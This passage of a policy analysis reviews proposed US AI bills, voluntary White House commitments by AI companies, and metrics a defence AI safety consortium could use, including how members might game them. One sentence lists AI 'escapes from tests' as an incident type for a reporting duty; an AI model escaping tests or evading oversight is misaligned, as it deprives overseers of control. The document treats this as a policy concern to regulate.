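Congress has plenty of drafts to choose from. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models:

- **The MONITOR Act**, from Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some harm their models do to third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.
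- **The FRONTIER Act**, in its revised form, sets no binding safety standards. The July version would have overridden new state laws on audits and incident reports, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. The revised one leaves stronger state laws alone.

Warner's bill would instead require a developer to give the NSA access to a frontier model 21 days before release, or pay at least $100,000 for each day the model is on the market. Before any fines applied, the developer would get seven days to withdraw the model and hand over access. A large developer might consider the minimum fine of $6 million a reasonable price for a two-month head start. Following the NSA's advice would also be voluntary, so a developer could grant access, ignore the findings and release the model on day 22.

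In November another bipartisan bill proposed a board to review cyber and AI failures, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*. None of these bills is law. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills got through committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

A short statute would help a defence consortium more than any of these bills in full. It would create a duty to report incidents, including escapes from tests, and powers to demand records and temporarily halt a release. The consortium could then keep the technical definitions in its own rules and revise them as models change.

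### The record on earlier pledges

Companies have kept their earlier AI pledges unevenly. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies, including Palantir, made voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and sharing information. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

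A company that scores zero may be protecting its weights and have good reasons not to describe how. But the buyer can't tell whether the company is secretive or careless, and theft of weights is a particular worry for a defence ministry. The Senate bill's reports on security practices would let officials, though not the public, tell the difference.

In an index cited by KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models approached certain limits. Such a promise doesn't constrain a company until its models are close to the limit, so early compliance is weak evidence of what the company will do later.

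The White House Accord had no dates when six companies signed it in September. It has some now. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company agreed to in early December:

| Deadline | Commitment | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Little, because a company could rename an existing team |
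| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, if the company gives it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | Whether it appears, and whether it contains dates |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Nothing, unless the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee | Almost nothing, since a company can aim and fail |

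The deadlines are an improvement, and a company that names no auditor by New Year will face questions. But the commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Because the Accord doesn't define a qualified auditor, some signatories could probably count assessors they already have as qualified. A ministry that buys from a signatory can ask for more than the public will get: the auditor's contract, the list of systems it covers, the date of the first report and the minutes of the board committee.

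### Measuring whether the body works

The number of incident reports is a poor measure of safety. A rise in the first year may mean only that members have started to report. The consortium needs measures that are harder to misread, with thresholds it sets in advance. These figures are starting points:

| Measure | Threshold | How a member or the body could game it | Counter-check |
|---|---|---|---|
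| Serious findings fixed on time | 90% within 60 days | Call serious findings minor, or close them on a promise | Testers grade each finding and close it only after a retest |
| Repeat failures | Under 5% of repaired flaws return within a year | Describe the old flaw as a new one | Testers keep variants of each attack and rerun them |
| Tests refused | None for products in service | Never ask for a test the member would refuse | Record every test the assessors wanted, before talks begin |
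| Sanctions | A written decision within 30 days of every confirmed breach | Punish small suppliers and excuse large ones | Report sanctions by the size of the member |
| Late discovery | Outsiders spot fewer than one in five incidents first | Date the discovery to suit the deadline | Inspect messages and logs from the weeks before |

Reclassifying findings is probably the easiest way for a member to inflate its score. A member that fixes 14 of 20 serious findings on time scores 70%. If it persuades someone to reclassify five of the six late ones as minor, its score rises to 14 out of 15, or 93%, and it passes without repairing anything more. Percentages based on small numbers can also mislead. Fixing nine findings out of ten on time meets the threshold but is compatible with a true rate as low as 55%, so the consortium should always publish the counts beside the percentages.

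There is no good target for the number of members sanctioned. Zero sanctions could mean that every member follows the rules or that the body is afraid to sanction its largest members, and a quota would encourage it to punish trivial breaches. Counting how many breaches led to a decision avoids both problems.

Unreported incidents are the hardest to measure, but the consortium can estimate their number. Suppose members report 40 incidents in a year. Inspectors who haven't seen those reports search a sample of logs across all members and find 30 incidents, 12 of which members had also reported. Members therefore reported 40% of the incidents the inspectors found. If their 40 reports are also 40% of the total, there were about 100 incidents, of which about 42 were neither reported nor found by inspectors. Ecologists use much the same method to count fish in a lake. It assumes that members and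 inspectors find incidents independently. If both mostly pick up the obvious incidents, the true total is higher than 100.

Secrecy makes all these tricks easier. An outsider who reads that members fixed 95% of serious findings can't tell whether the findings were serious or whether anyone retested them. The body also has a motive to make the figures look better, since its budget may depend on them. It could publish totals without technical details, such as 60 serious findings, 51 fixed on time and three tests refused. A security-cleared inspector who reports to the legislature could then check a random tenth of the files behind those totals.

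The consortium can also guard against rewriting by publishing a digital fingerprint of each secret report on the day it arrives. The fingerprint is a short code that reveals nothing about the contents but changes if anybody alters a word. Years later, an inspector could use it to confirm that the archived report is the one that came in. Fingerprints don't help with incidents that nobody reported, so the log searches matter more.

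Even honest figures on repairs and reports don't show whether military AI has become safer. Responsible Care looked successful until researchers compared its members with other firms. A ministry with 20 AI products could arrange a similar comparison by choosing ten at random to enter the scheme a year before the others and having the same inspectors search the logs of all 20. It would have to exclude from the random selection any product too dangerous to leave out of the scheme for a year, and 20 products are enough to reveal only a large difference. The ministry would have to decide on this before the scheme begins, because once every product has joined, it will have nothing to compare them with.
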